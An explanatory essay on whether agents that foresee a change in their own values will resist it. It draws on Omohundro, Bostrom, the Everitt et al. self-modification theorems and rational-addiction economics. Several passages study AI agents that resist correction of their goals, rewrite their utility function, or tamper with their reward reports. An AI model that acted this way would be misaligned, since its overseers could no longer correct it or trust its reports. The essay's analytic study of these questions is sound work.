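# Why agents that foresee preference corruption still fall into it

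## The argument that an agent will protect its own values

According to this argument, an agent that can foresee a change in its own values will judge the change by its current values and therefore refuse it. An agent here is anything that chooses its acts in pursuit of goals, whether a person or a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), illustrates the claim with a thought experiment in which someone offers Mahatma Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and expects that he would kill if he took it. He refuses because he wants people to stay alive.

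People often fail to protect their own values. Someone can know that a drug is addictive, hate the idea of becoming an addict, and take the drug anyway. Someone else makes a resolution in the morning, expects to break it, and breaks it by the evening. The drug user undergoes preference corruption, which is a change in what an agent wants that the agent's earlier values condemn. If the argument about Gandhi is sound, an agent that foresees preference corruption should avoid it. Either the argument has a gap, or it describes agents that differ from people in some way, in which case some machines might differ from those agents in the same way.

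### The steps

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), applied the argument to AI systems of any design. He listed several "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced system will show unless someone counteracts them, and one of these is to protect its goals from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called this tendency goal-content integrity. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. An agent would protect its goals because it has good reason to, just as most people have good reason to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do it.

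1. An agent predicts what each act open to it would lead to, and picks the act whose results it values most.
2. One of those acts would change the agent's own goals, and the agent can tell that it would.
3. Later acts follow later goals. With new goals, the agent would stop working for the old ones and might work against them.
4. The agent values these results by the goals it has at the moment of choosing.
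5. By those goals, a future in which it works for something else is a worse future. So it refuses the change, unless the change brings something that its present goals rate more highly still.

Bostrom's version rests mainly on step 3, the claim that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He restricts this to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent can drop a subgoal without loss, as a commuter does when a rail strike rules out taking the train. For software that can copy itself or move between machines, Bostrom thinks keeping the same final goals matters more than survival, because a copy with those goals will carry on the work.

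In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on his paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a random mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion. His later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. In the talk, he also argues that such a system has a strong motive to study itself closely before it alters anything, because an improvement to its algorithms benefits it for its whole future and a slight accidental change to its goals does damage for just as long. On this view, a capable agent will put some effort into gaining foresight.

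Step 4 is the one that tends to confuse people, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked to explain it when they restated the argument in 2025, in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* contrasts the pill with an old joke about a man who is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. The joke is funny because the man objects only to the taste of spinach, so he would have no objection if he came to like it. But murder is wrong because someone dies, and a pill that makes killing pleasant doesn't make that any less bad.

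*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* asks why a very intelligent machine would not notice that its goals were strange and fix them. It answers that the machine would judge its strange goals differently from its false beliefs. A machine that keeps mispredicting experiments has reason to fix its predictions, whatever its goal. But if a machine wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will find on reflection that wanting them leads to more of them, which by its own standards is a reason to keep the goal. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* concludes that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stop others from changing that goal.

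The argument allows for exceptions, which Omohundro and Bostrom list. An agent might add a taste for revenge to its goals and let its rivals see this to deter them from attacking. It might drop a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and rarely matters. It might change its goals because it already wants to become more compassionate. In each case the change serves the agent's present goals, so the last clause of step 5 covers it.

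Omohundro considers a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register and whose goal is to make that number as large as possible. The robot can increase the number without playing chess, which Omohundro compares to a rat pressing a lever that stimulates its pleasure centres and to an alcoholic taking a drink. His remedy is to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. That may well work for a drinker who only ever wanted the feeling, but it does much less for one who drank despite wanting to stay sober for the sake of his children, because his goal was already about the world.

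### The same argument with numbers

Economists and AI theorists state the argument using a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. A chess program's utility function might count the games it wins. Outcomes are uncertain, so the agent compares acts by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is given the act. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between utility and expected utility with a trip to buy orange juice. News that the shop has run out lowers the expected utility of driving there but doesn't change how much the driver likes orange juice.

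A discount factor is a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a benefit for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 a year, a benefit of 100 counts for 90 if it is one year away and 81 if it is two. Self-modification is any act by which an agent changes its own values, decision rule or later behaviour, such as swallowing Gandhi's pill or, for a program, rewriting its own code. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalizes a later option, such as a guest handing over the car keys before the first drink.

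Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug gives pleasure worth 10 today, and that addiction would do harm worth 5 in each of the next ten years, judged by the user's current values. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total harm is about 29, so an agent that follows the five steps doesn't take the drug. But if the chance of addiction is only one in ten, the expected harm is about 3, and the agent takes it. The agent also takes it if addiction is certain but the discount factor is 0.5, because the total harm is then just under 5.

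Someone who takes the drug because one of those calculations favors it is not a counterexample to the argument, however badly things turn out, because they judged the change acceptable by the values they had at the time. This rules out a fair number of apparent counterexamples, though it is hard to say how many, because a reckless person and a person acting against their own values can look the same from outside. The problem cases for the argument are people who calculate that refusing the drug is better, by 29 to 10, and take it anyway.

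Discounting the future at a constant rate does not by itself make people plan one thing and do another. It shrinks a loss and a gain that fall on the same date by the same proportion, however distant the date, so a trade that will be worth making then is worth planning for now. Bostrom uses this in a different setting to show that an agent that discounts the future would still want to launch a space probe a hundred million years from now. The probe's returns count for almost nothing today, but so do the resources needed to send it.

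### An objection about timing

Some philosophers dispute that these steps establish their conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that giving up a goal does not break any rule of means-rationality, the part of rationality concerned with choosing suitable means to one's ends. An agent is at fault for not taking the means to a goal only while it has that goal, so the fault cannot arise once the agent has dropped it.

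A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with a simplified version of one of the paper's cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, so nothing she does that day is irrational. The critic argues that her mistake is deciding not to press the button on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall then and chooses the option that ensures there won't be one.

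Another participant in the discussion stated the disagreement formally. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the agent's present values, and Vₜ its values at time t. One kind of agent maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) over all future times, so it judges every later state by its present values and refuses Gandhi's pill. Another kind maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), so it judges each state by the values it will have at that time and would like to swap its goals at once for some that are very easy to satisfy.

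The critic seems right about Marian, who wants the wall to be blue, not just to do whatever she feels like on the day. But the paper has a point about the general claim. Having a goal does not determine which of the two sums an agent maximises, so step 4 is a separate assumption that an agent might not satisfy. A defender of the paper can accept that a machine could protect its goals for other reasons, and deny only that instrumental rationality alone requires this. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal theorem that agents will protect their goals if they judge the future by their present utility function. People who dread addiction are mostly like Marian. They care now about what will happen to their health and their families later, and it would not comfort them to hear that by then they will have stopped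 caring.

### Corruption, learning and lapses

Many changes in what people want are not corruption. Some are ordinary learning, as when a person who liked the idea of orange juice finds out that most brands taste bad. Others are deeper, but the person still welcomes them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who saw no reason to care about slavery, because the enslaved belonged to another group, and who later came to care. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. This person foresees a change in their final values and may look forward to it.

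Whether a change is corruption therefore depends on what the agent thought of it beforehand, not on how the agent feels afterwards. After taking the pill, Gandhi might be content as a killer, and his contentment would be part of what he had feared before taking it.

A lapse is different again because the preference changes only briefly. A dieter plans on Monday to skip the cake at Friday's party, eats it on Friday, and on Saturday wishes he hadn't. Economists call this a preference reversal, which means choosing one option in advance and the other when it becomes immediate, with no new information in between. For an hour or so the dieter wanted the cake more, but by Saturday he ranked cake and health as he had on Monday.

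Lapses matter because they can be the way into something lasting. Suppose a woman has resolved never to take a certain drug. At a party she badly wants it for ten minutes, and she takes it. The next morning her old values are back and she regrets the whole evening, but the drug has left her with a slightly stronger craving, which makes the next lapse a little more likely. After enough of these she wants the drug most of the time, and she may have stopped minding that she does. Her earlier values condemn the result as firmly as Gandhi's condemn the pill. Yet she never faced a choice between keeping her values and losing them. She faced a number of choices about single evenings. Gandhi's pill packs the whole change into one decision, which makes the example clear and also rather unlike most of life. (A Gandhi who is offered a long series of weak pills is in a different position, and a worse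 one.)

### What it means to foresee a change

Foresight here means correctly predicting, before making a choice, that an act will change one's later preferences. In the story, Gandhi "knows what the pill does", which means he knows that it will change his desires and that the new desire will be strong enough that he will act on it. He decides whether to take the pill based on this knowledge.

People can be said to know what they are getting into even when they misjudge how much their desires will change, or don't think about it when they act. A patient starting strong painkillers may have read in the leaflet that people get hooked, but imagine the craving as something like missing a morning coffee. She knows that her desires may change but badly underestimates how much. A smoker who has given up three times knows very well how strong the craving is. He may still accept a cigarette from a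 friend in the middle of a conversation and light it before he thinks about it, in which case his knowledge was accurate but had no effect on what he did.

The argument has three requirements. The agent must know that its desires will change, or step 2 fails and it never sees that its values are at stake. It must also not underestimate the strength of the new desires, or the comparison in step 5 comes out wrong. In the earlier example, lowering the yearly harm from addiction from 5 to 1 reduces the total from about 29 to about 6, which makes the drug look worth taking. Finally, the agent must act on its forecast, or step 1 fails because it isn't choosing by predicted results. The rest of the text examines which requirement is missing in each kind of failure.

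## What the protection theorem proves and what it assumes

The Gandhi story assumes that he has perfect foresight. A mathematical version of the argument has to state such assumptions in its definitions, where they are easier to inspect. Everitt and colleagues built one in 2016 to find out when the argument fails.

At each step, the theorem's agent picks an action and receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for any history. The utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. For each possible action, the agent adds up the utilities it expects at all future steps, discounted by a constant factor γ per step, and it picks the action with the highest total.

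Every action in the model has two parts. One part, such as a chess move, affects the world. The other determines what the agent will be at the next step. In one version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly. In the other, it picks its next utility function and then follows the policy that is best by that function. The agent can stay as it is by picking the policy or utility function it already has. It can also make almost any change to itself at any step, which is more power than a real machine is likely to have. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate this power on purpose, because an agent with less power to change itself has fewer ways to harm itself.

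### Three ways to value a change

To evaluate a change to itself, such an agent needs to know which utility function will score the later steps and whose behaviour to expect at those steps. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in how they settle these two questions. Here, uₜ is the utility function the agent has at time t, and hₖ is the history up to step k.

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just after that step. It maximises the expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ) over all steps k from t onwards, so it aims to be satisfied at each moment by the standards it has at that moment. The ignorant agent scores every step by its present utility function, uₜ, but predicts its future actions as if it will keep its present policy, even if it modifies itself now. The realistic agent also scores every step by uₜ, but predicts each later action from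 the policy it will have at that step.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with the constant 1, which would make it fully satisfied whatever happens. They give no figures, so suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent now earns 0.6 points a step. After the rewrite, it would no longer care which moves it made, and it would earn 0.1 points a step by its old utility function. Earning x points at every step is worth x + 0.9x + 0.81x and so on, or 10x in total.

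| Agent | Utility function that scores later steps | Policy it expects to act | Value of the rewrite | Value of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | The present one | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one in force by then | 1 | 6 |

These values count from the move after the rewrite. The agent also plays one ordinary move in the same step as the rewrite, and including that move raises the realistic agent's value to 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, still far below 6.

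### What happens to the hedonistic and ignorant agents

By Theorem 14, rewriting the goal to "always satisfied" is optimal for a hedonistic agent in any situation. No utility function can assign more than 1 at a step, and the rewritten one assigns exactly 1 at every step, so no other choice can do better. According to Everitt and colleagues, the worst result is an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its satisfaction and is hard to stop. The agent might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

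Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem also holds for a version of the hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later behaviour, so poor foresight doesn't explain why the agent goes wrong. This version predicts that it will start losing at chess and types the command anyway. Its old utility function gives that outcome a very low score, but the agent doesn't use that score when it chooses.

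The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its goal. Theorem 15 compares two courses of action that differ only in how the agent changes itself at one step, and the ignorant agent gives both exactly the same value. It forecasts that its present policy will make all the later choices, and neither the percepts nor the scores depend on the record of past changes, so the sums that give the two values match term by term. Such an agent may ruin itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

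Designers who assume that a machine's actions affect only the world outside it will typically build an ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues also mention in passing an agent whose model of the world includes self-modification but which still values its options as an ignorant agent would. It is much like a smoker who knows all about cravings and lights the cigarette without thinking.

### What Theorem 16 guarantees

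Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent. If the agent's first policy is optimal under its first utility function, then at every later step it performs as well as that policy would have, measured by the first utility function, however often it has modified itself.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act worse than the first policy after some percept. The agent thinks every percept has some chance of occurring, so choosing that successor would give a lower expected total than keeping the first policy. An agent that is still acting optimally therefore does not choose it, so its next policy also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

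Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) give a shorter proof of the theorem in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. If the agent's behaviour at step t fell short of the best by an expected amount δ, its plan as valued at step 1 would fall short by at least γᵗ⁻¹δ. A perfect optimiser's plan doesn't fall short at all, so δ must be zero. They add that the result holds only "almost surely", meaning that it can fail on events of probability zero. This correction seems to have no effect in either paper, since both assume that the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability. Without that assumption, an agent could hand over to a successor that behaves terribly after an event the agent considers impossible, because doing so would not lower its expected utility.

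The theorem guarantees how the agent behaves but leaves it free to alter its code. A realistic agent may switch to a policy that runs faster and makes equally good moves. It may also adopt a successor that would behave badly in situations that its own actions will never lead to. The theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. The chess agent's goal is the reward that the interface reports, so it might keep that goal but tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

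Everitt and colleagues concede that a realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology. They measure performance by the first utility function with a correct forecast of later policies, which is exactly what the realistic agent maximises. The theorem adds that the good behaviour is passed on to later policies, even though the designer chooses only the first policy and each policy then chooses the next.

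The same protection works against a designer who wants to correct a mistake in the first utility function. If the utility function is supposed to improve as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a rock-gathering agent keeps its reward function intact by avoiding the user, and it goes on gathering rocks. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to avoid this effect by turning any goal that puts no value on its own preservation into one that accepts updates, under a condition on how the world responds.

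### How this improves on Hibbard's result

Hibbard (2012) had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His Proposition 4 shows that an agent choosing an action and its next policy together will keep its policy forever. He argues by contradiction. If switching were strictly better, the new policy would have to do better than the old one at some later point, but the old policy already picks the best available option at every point.

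The proposition assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last condition by asking why an agent would go to the trouble of changing itself for no gain. The condition is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on it, because it makes the agent keep its current policy whenever a change would be equally good.

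Everitt and colleagues drop this condition. Their Theorem 16 shows that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, however the agent breaks ties, whereas Hibbard shows only that at least one optimal policy never changes itself. They point out that Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent is indifferent between all changes to itself, so leaving itself alone is always among its best options, and only a tie-breaking rule keeps it from making harmful changes. Proposition 4 therefore cannot distinguish an agent that protects its values from one that hasn't damaged them yet.

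### Six premises

In their conclusion, Everitt and colleagues name two things an agent needs in order to protect its goals. It has to anticipate the consequences of changing itself, and it has to judge the future by its current utility function. The definitions and the proof contain more than that. Written out in full, the premises are these:

1. The agent judges the whole future by its present values, and nothing else that it cares about comes with the change.
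2. Its later selves weigh time as it does now.
3. It correctly predicts what the change will do to its later behaviour.
4. Its judgement controls what it does.
5. It picks the best option exactly, and not just one that is nearly as good.
6. Every change in its values passes through its own choice.

The realistic agent scores every later step with uₜ, the utility function it has when it chooses. In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter suggested that the paper was just describing Theorem 14. One of its authors disagreed, because the paper does not predict that agents will change their goals. The theorem doesn't settle whether Marian was irrational to let her painting goal lapse, because Everitt and colleagues assume one answer when they define a realistic agent.

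The other half of this premise is less obvious and may matter more for human cases. The theorem assumes that neither utility nor percepts depend on the changes an agent makes to itself. This excludes Omohundro's vengeful agent, because its rivals' reaction to the change would affect what it observes. The model also lets the agent combine any act in the world with any next policy, so it never has to give up anything to stay as it is. A realistic agent in a world with drugs could choose the pleasure with one part of its action and choose to keep its values with the other. With real drugs, the same dose causes both the pleasure and the craving, so refusing the craving means giving up the pleasure.

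All the policies in the model share one constant discount factor. The proof treats changing nothing as safe because it assumes that a later self with the same goal will follow the same plan. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the agent discounts the future. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that an agent's plans are stable in every environment only if the weights it gives to future dates at each age are a fixed multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start. If the agent applies the same schedule at every age, counting from the present, only a constant discount factor meets this condition. With any other such schedule, an agent can protect its utility function perfectly and still change its plan later.

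Hibbard's general framework allows other kinds of discounting, but his proof about self-modification assumes a constant discount factor. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that constant discounting follows neither from rationality nor from how people behave. Economists adopted it because it simplifies the mathematics. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

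The realistic agent predicts each later action from the policy that will actually choose it. To do this, the agent has to know exactly how it will behave after each change it could make, and the model assumes that it does. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is a more realistic treatment in which the agent must learn what its changes do.

Tětek and colleagues studied perfect optimisers with slightly wrong beliefs about their environment and found that the ability to self-modify does not increase their worst-case loss. But those agents still know which policy they are choosing, so the finding does not cover agents that are wrong about their own later behaviour, like the patient who expects craving to feel like missing a morning coffee.

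An agent can't rely on more computing power to supply the missing knowledge either. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) discusses agents that approve a change to themselves only after finding a suitable proof about it. Logic limits how far any system can reason about itself. An agent with too much freedom to do so can become inconsistent and accept obviously bad changes, while one with too little can't approve even obviously good ones.

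The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that an agent's judgement controls its actions. The model defines an agent as taking the action with the highest value, so an agent that works out that refusing is worth 6 and rewriting is worth 1 cannot then rewrite anyway.

The proof assumes that the agent optimizes exactly, so it rejects any successor that is even slightly worse. An agent that only gets close to the best option may accept some slightly worse successors, and Tětek and colleagues show that the resulting losses can grow over time.

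In the model, an agent's policy or utility function changes only through the second part of its own action. Everitt and colleagues state in a footnote that they leave out changes made by someone else, such as the agent's creator. Hibbard's condition that the environment has no access to the program also excludes outside changes. Other work drops this restriction. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), put agents in environments that can read and rewrite their code, and found that the agents' mortality then becomes an issue. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), defined a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify.

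Ordinary learning is also not self-modification under the model's definition. Q-learning, a standard method for learning from reward which actions work best, changes how a program behaves in a given situation. Everitt and colleagues do not count this as a change of policy, because in their framework a policy responds to the entire history, and the program follows the same learning rule throughout. Nor would they count a habit that grows through repeated reward. The habit is what the original policy does after that history, not a change the agent chose to make to itself, and the theorem offers no protection unless the original policy was optimal.

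### The reply that people are not such agents

A defender of the theorem can answer the human counterexamples by saying that people are not the agents it describes. This is logically correct because the theorem is a conditional statement, so someone who relapses after two years without drinking cannot refute it. If all six premises had held, the relapse would not have happened, so at least one must have failed.

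But if people are exempt from the theorem because they don't meet its premises, then we can't apply it to any other agent until someone shows that the agent meets them. Omohundro wanted a conclusion about AI systems of any design, and a theorem about realistic agents can't establish that on its own. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies decision theory to agents whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires, which is consistent with Bostrom's conjecture but much weaker than a guarantee.

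Greater intelligence may help agents satisfy some of the theorem's premises, but it seems unlikely to secure others. Everitt and colleagues describe perfect rationality as a possible limit of increasing intelligence. This seems plausible for prediction and exact calculation, since a more capable agent should forecast better and make fewer errors. Tětek and colleagues are doubtful, and think that perfect optimisation and perfect knowledge are probably out of reach in any complex environment. Other premises don't seem to depend on intelligence. The hedonistic chess agent will type the command however intelligent it is, because that is the best move by its own decision rule. Similarly, Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent can meet economists' definition of rationality even if its later selves will disagree with its plans. Whether anything other than the agent itself can alter its values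 depends on how it is built and who has access to it.

One can respond to any relapse by saying that a premise of the theorem must have failed, so this response is informative only with separate evidence about which premise it was. If the patient on painkillers said beforehand how strong she expected the craving to be, her estimate can be compared with what she later felt. If a smoker's forecast was accurate and he smoked anyway, a bad forecast is not the explanation, and one has to check whether he was acting on the forecast at all.

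A failed premise doesn't by itself make an agent corrupt its values. The ignorant chess agent has no more reason to type the command than not to, so it might play for years without typing it, but nothing would stop it from doing so.

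## When present values accept the change

The theorem assumes that an agent judges the whole future by its present values, and that nothing else it cares about comes with the change. Either assumption can fail even if the agent forecasts perfectly, discounts at a constant rate and always acts on its judgement. When one does, the agent has no objection to the change, even though it foresees exactly what the change will do to it.

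### What it costs to buy a goal

The realistic chess agent values staying as it is at 6 points and the rewrite at 1, counting from the move after the rewrite. It should therefore agree to type the command if someone offers it anything worth more than 5 points in return. The offer has to count under its present utility function, which scores wins at its interface, whoever plays the moves. A programmer might offer to connect a stronger chess program that will add 0.55 points a step once the agent has stopped caring about chess. The agent would then expect 0.65 points a step instead of 0.6, or 6.5 in total against 6, so its present devotion to chess would lead it to accept the rewrite.

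The reward an agent needs to accept the rewrite depends on how patient it is. The rewrite loses the agent 0.5 points per step, so the total discounted loss is 0.5/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The loss is 1 point when γ is 0.5, 5 points when it is 0.9, and 50 points when it is 0.99. An impatient agent will therefore give up its goals for a small reward, even though it makes no error about what it is giving up.

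The agent also has to consider whether the buyer will deliver the stronger chess program, because after the rewrite it won't care about chess and won't complain if the program never arrives. A student who expects a career in banking to make her selfish may have a similar worry. She might take the job anyway, planning to give most of her salary to charity, but her later self may prefer to keep the money.

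A threat, like a payment, can give an agent reason to accept a change in its goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, so it keeps the one it has. Then a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to switch. If defiance would leave the world with fewer paperclips than obedience, the machine's current goal now favors switching. The paper adds that a machine's reasoning in such cases may depend on its decision theory, meaning its account of what makes a choice rational. This seems right, since an agent known never to give in might receive fewer threats.

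An agent can accept some changes without getting anything in return. In the online discussion of the timing problem, one participant imagined a machine that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. It has two steps left, gathering materials and making the clips. If killing could not gain it any paperclips in the second step, then during the first step it can drop its rule against killing and still do exactly what it would have done. By its present values, it loses nothing by changing, as long as it is right about the second step.

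*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a version of the protection argument in which a pure maximiser will never choose an act that it predicts will alter its utility function. "Never" is too strong if the act can also bring about enough of what the agent wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a related gap in the argument that AI systems will resist shutdown. Staying alive may help an agent achieve one of its goals but may not help with its goals taken together. Likewise, someone who wants to be both kind and rich has a reason to stay kind, but may also have a reason to become less kind if that would make them richer.

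### Addiction as a bargain

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) describe people who accept addiction on terms like these. They claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximize utility over time. Their addict forecasts correctly, discounts the future at a constant rate and carries out the plan. The only premise of the theorem that clearly fails here is that nothing desirable comes with the change.

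In the model, a person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S). Here c is the present use of the addictive good, y is the consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that sums up past use. The stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS,

so it grows with use and decays at a rate δ. If δ is 0.5 a year, someone who uses 10 units a year will end up with a stock of 20, because 10 units then wear off each year. Becker and Murphy also let people spend money to shrink the stock faster, as a smoker might by paying for treatment. The person chooses a plan that maximises the total of u over a lifetime, with utility at time t multiplied by e^(−σt). The rate σ measures impatience, and because it is constant the person has no reason to abandon the plan later.

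With a harmful good, a larger stock of past consumption makes the person worse off, and a given dose satisfies less than it used to, which is called tolerance. But for the good to be addictive, the stock must also increase the benefit of using a little more. A heavy smoker may enjoy life less than a non-smoker and still get more out of the next cigarette than the non-smoker would.

The person weighs that benefit against what Becker and Murphy call the full price, which is the market price plus the money value of the future harm. If a pack costs 5 dollars and adds 4 dollars' worth of harm later, the person buys it only if it is worth more than 9 dollars now. The full price rises as the stock grows, because each addition to a large stock does more harm than the same addition to a small one. Past use therefore increases present use only if it raises the benefit by more than it raises the full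 price. In a simplified version of the model, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) · α_cS > −α_SS.

The term α_cS measures how much a larger stock raises the value of an extra unit of use, and −α_SS, which is positive, measures how quickly the harm from additional stock increases. Impatience and a stock that fades quickly both make the condition easier to meet, because they make future harm count for less. But Becker and Murphy stress that impatience isn't necessary. If α_cS is large enough, someone who cares a great deal about the future can still become addicted.

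A strong enough effect of this kind creates a tipping point. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the stock S wears off each year (δ = 0.5) and a person's best plan is to use 0.6S − 2 units a year. At a stock of 20, the person uses 10 units and 10 wear off, so the stock stays the same. At 25, the person uses 13 and 12.5 wear off, so the stock grows and use keeps rising. At 15, the person uses 7 and 7.5 wear off, so the stock shrinks and use falls until it stops. If two people with identical tastes each follow their best plan, the one who starts at 19 can end up abstaining and the one who starts at 21 can end up a heavy user. In a fuller version of the model, the heavy user's consumption levels off at a high amount.

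Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little, and how a temporary strain such as a divorce or losing a job can start a permanent addiction. The strain pushes someone from 19 to 21, and the best plan still leads upwards after it has passed. Their model also implies that strong addictions have to end abruptly, or "cold turkey", which many people would take as a sign of a struggle with oneself.

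### What smokers do before a price rise

The model implies that an expected price rise next year reduces smoking this year, because smokers who expect to cut down when the price goes up have less to gain from building up a stock of past use now. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1990) tests this with American data. It estimates that a 10 percent price rise lasting one period reduces consumption by 3 percent in that period, 1.5 percent in the period after it and about 0.7 percent in the period before it. A permanent 10 percent rise reduces consumption by 4 percent in the short run and 7.5 percent in the long run. The version published in 1994 again reports a long-run response almost twice the short-run one.

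Only the 0.7 percent figure bears on foresight, because those smokers cut down before they had to pay more. The other figures would also fit smokers who never look ahead but whose habits take time to fade.

Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, repeated the test with data up to 1997 and at first found much the same pattern. They doubted that it reflected foresight, because smokers can hardly respond to a price that nobody has announced. Of 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures enacted only 8 at least a year before they took effect. The pattern might also have arisen because tobacco companies and state governments raised prices and taxes where smoking was already declining. When Gruber and Koszegi allowed each state to have its own trend over time, or looked only at changes from year to year, the effect of next year's price was smaller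 than its margin of error, and next year's tax seemed to increase smoking.

Gruber and Koszegi then devised a better test, recording when each state enacted a tax increase and when it took effect. In 68 cases the two dates were at least a month apart, so smokers could know about the increase before they had to pay it. Using monthly figures, they found that consumption fell during this period. This is much stronger evidence that smokers look ahead, because a smoker who cared only about money would be more likely to stock up before the increase. But the news might also have prompted some people to try to quit after putting it off.

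But smokers who foresee their later smoking do not necessarily approve of it. Gruber and Koszegi gave the smokers in the Becker–Murphy model a present bias, so that their later choices depart from their earlier plans. These smokers also cut down before an announced price rise, and Gruber and Koszegi could not tell them from rational addicts in the data. The difference matters for policy. If smokers are rational addicts, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smoking does to other people. If they have even a modest present bias, Gruber and Koszegi estimate that the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher, because it should also reflect the harm that smokers do to themselves against their own wishes.

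### Whether a bargain can be corruption

An agent can approve of selling its values even when the change is bad by those same values. One test is whether the agent would undo the change if it could keep the payment. The chess agent would, because it would regain its own contribution to the score. The person in Bostrom's example who decides to have a child would not, because loving the child is a large part of what makes having one attractive.

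A patient in severe pain may accept a drug knowing that she will probably come to crave it. She objects to the craving and would rather have the same relief without it, but she accepts it because she values the relief more. She foresaw this preference corruption and agreed to it. Her choice is consistent with the argument about Gandhi, which allows for a change that brings something the agent values more.

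Becker and Murphy's addict would also be glad to lose the harmful stock, S, if doing so took no sacrifice. Yet Becker and Murphy insist that the addict's preferences are stable. The function u never changes, and addiction is only a change in S, much as a person's wish for a coat changes with the weather. The earlier and later selves therefore always agree about what the later self should do. Suppose a woman thinks, before taking a drug, that if she becomes addicted she would rather suffer than steal from her mother. In the model she will still think so once she is addicted, but many people are frightened of addiction because it might change their minds about such things.

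The bargain therefore describes only part of human addiction, and it is hard to say how much. Someone who had accepted the terms would trust her later choices and have no reason to restrain herself in advance. But many addicts are torn about their habit and want more control over it, which is hard to explain if they are just carrying out a plan they agreed to.

### Dropping a goal without failing at it

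An agent might also give up a goal and get nothing in return, if it doesn't regard what follows as a failure. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (July 2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that such an agent is rational. They distinguish rationality about means from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom and Omohundro want a conclusion that applies to almost any intelligent machine, however strange its ends, so they can rely only on rationality about means.

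In the online discussion, Southan accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is often sensible. This is compatible with Gallow's finding of a bias towards preserving desires.

The paper's claim that dropping a goal breaks no rule about means is easier to understand through what philosophers call the wide-scope view. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* describes it as a requirement either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. If a man intends to catch an early train and has to get up at six to do it, he is irrational if he keeps that intention and also plans to sleep until eight. He can meet the requirement equally well by setting an alarm for six or by deciding not to travel.

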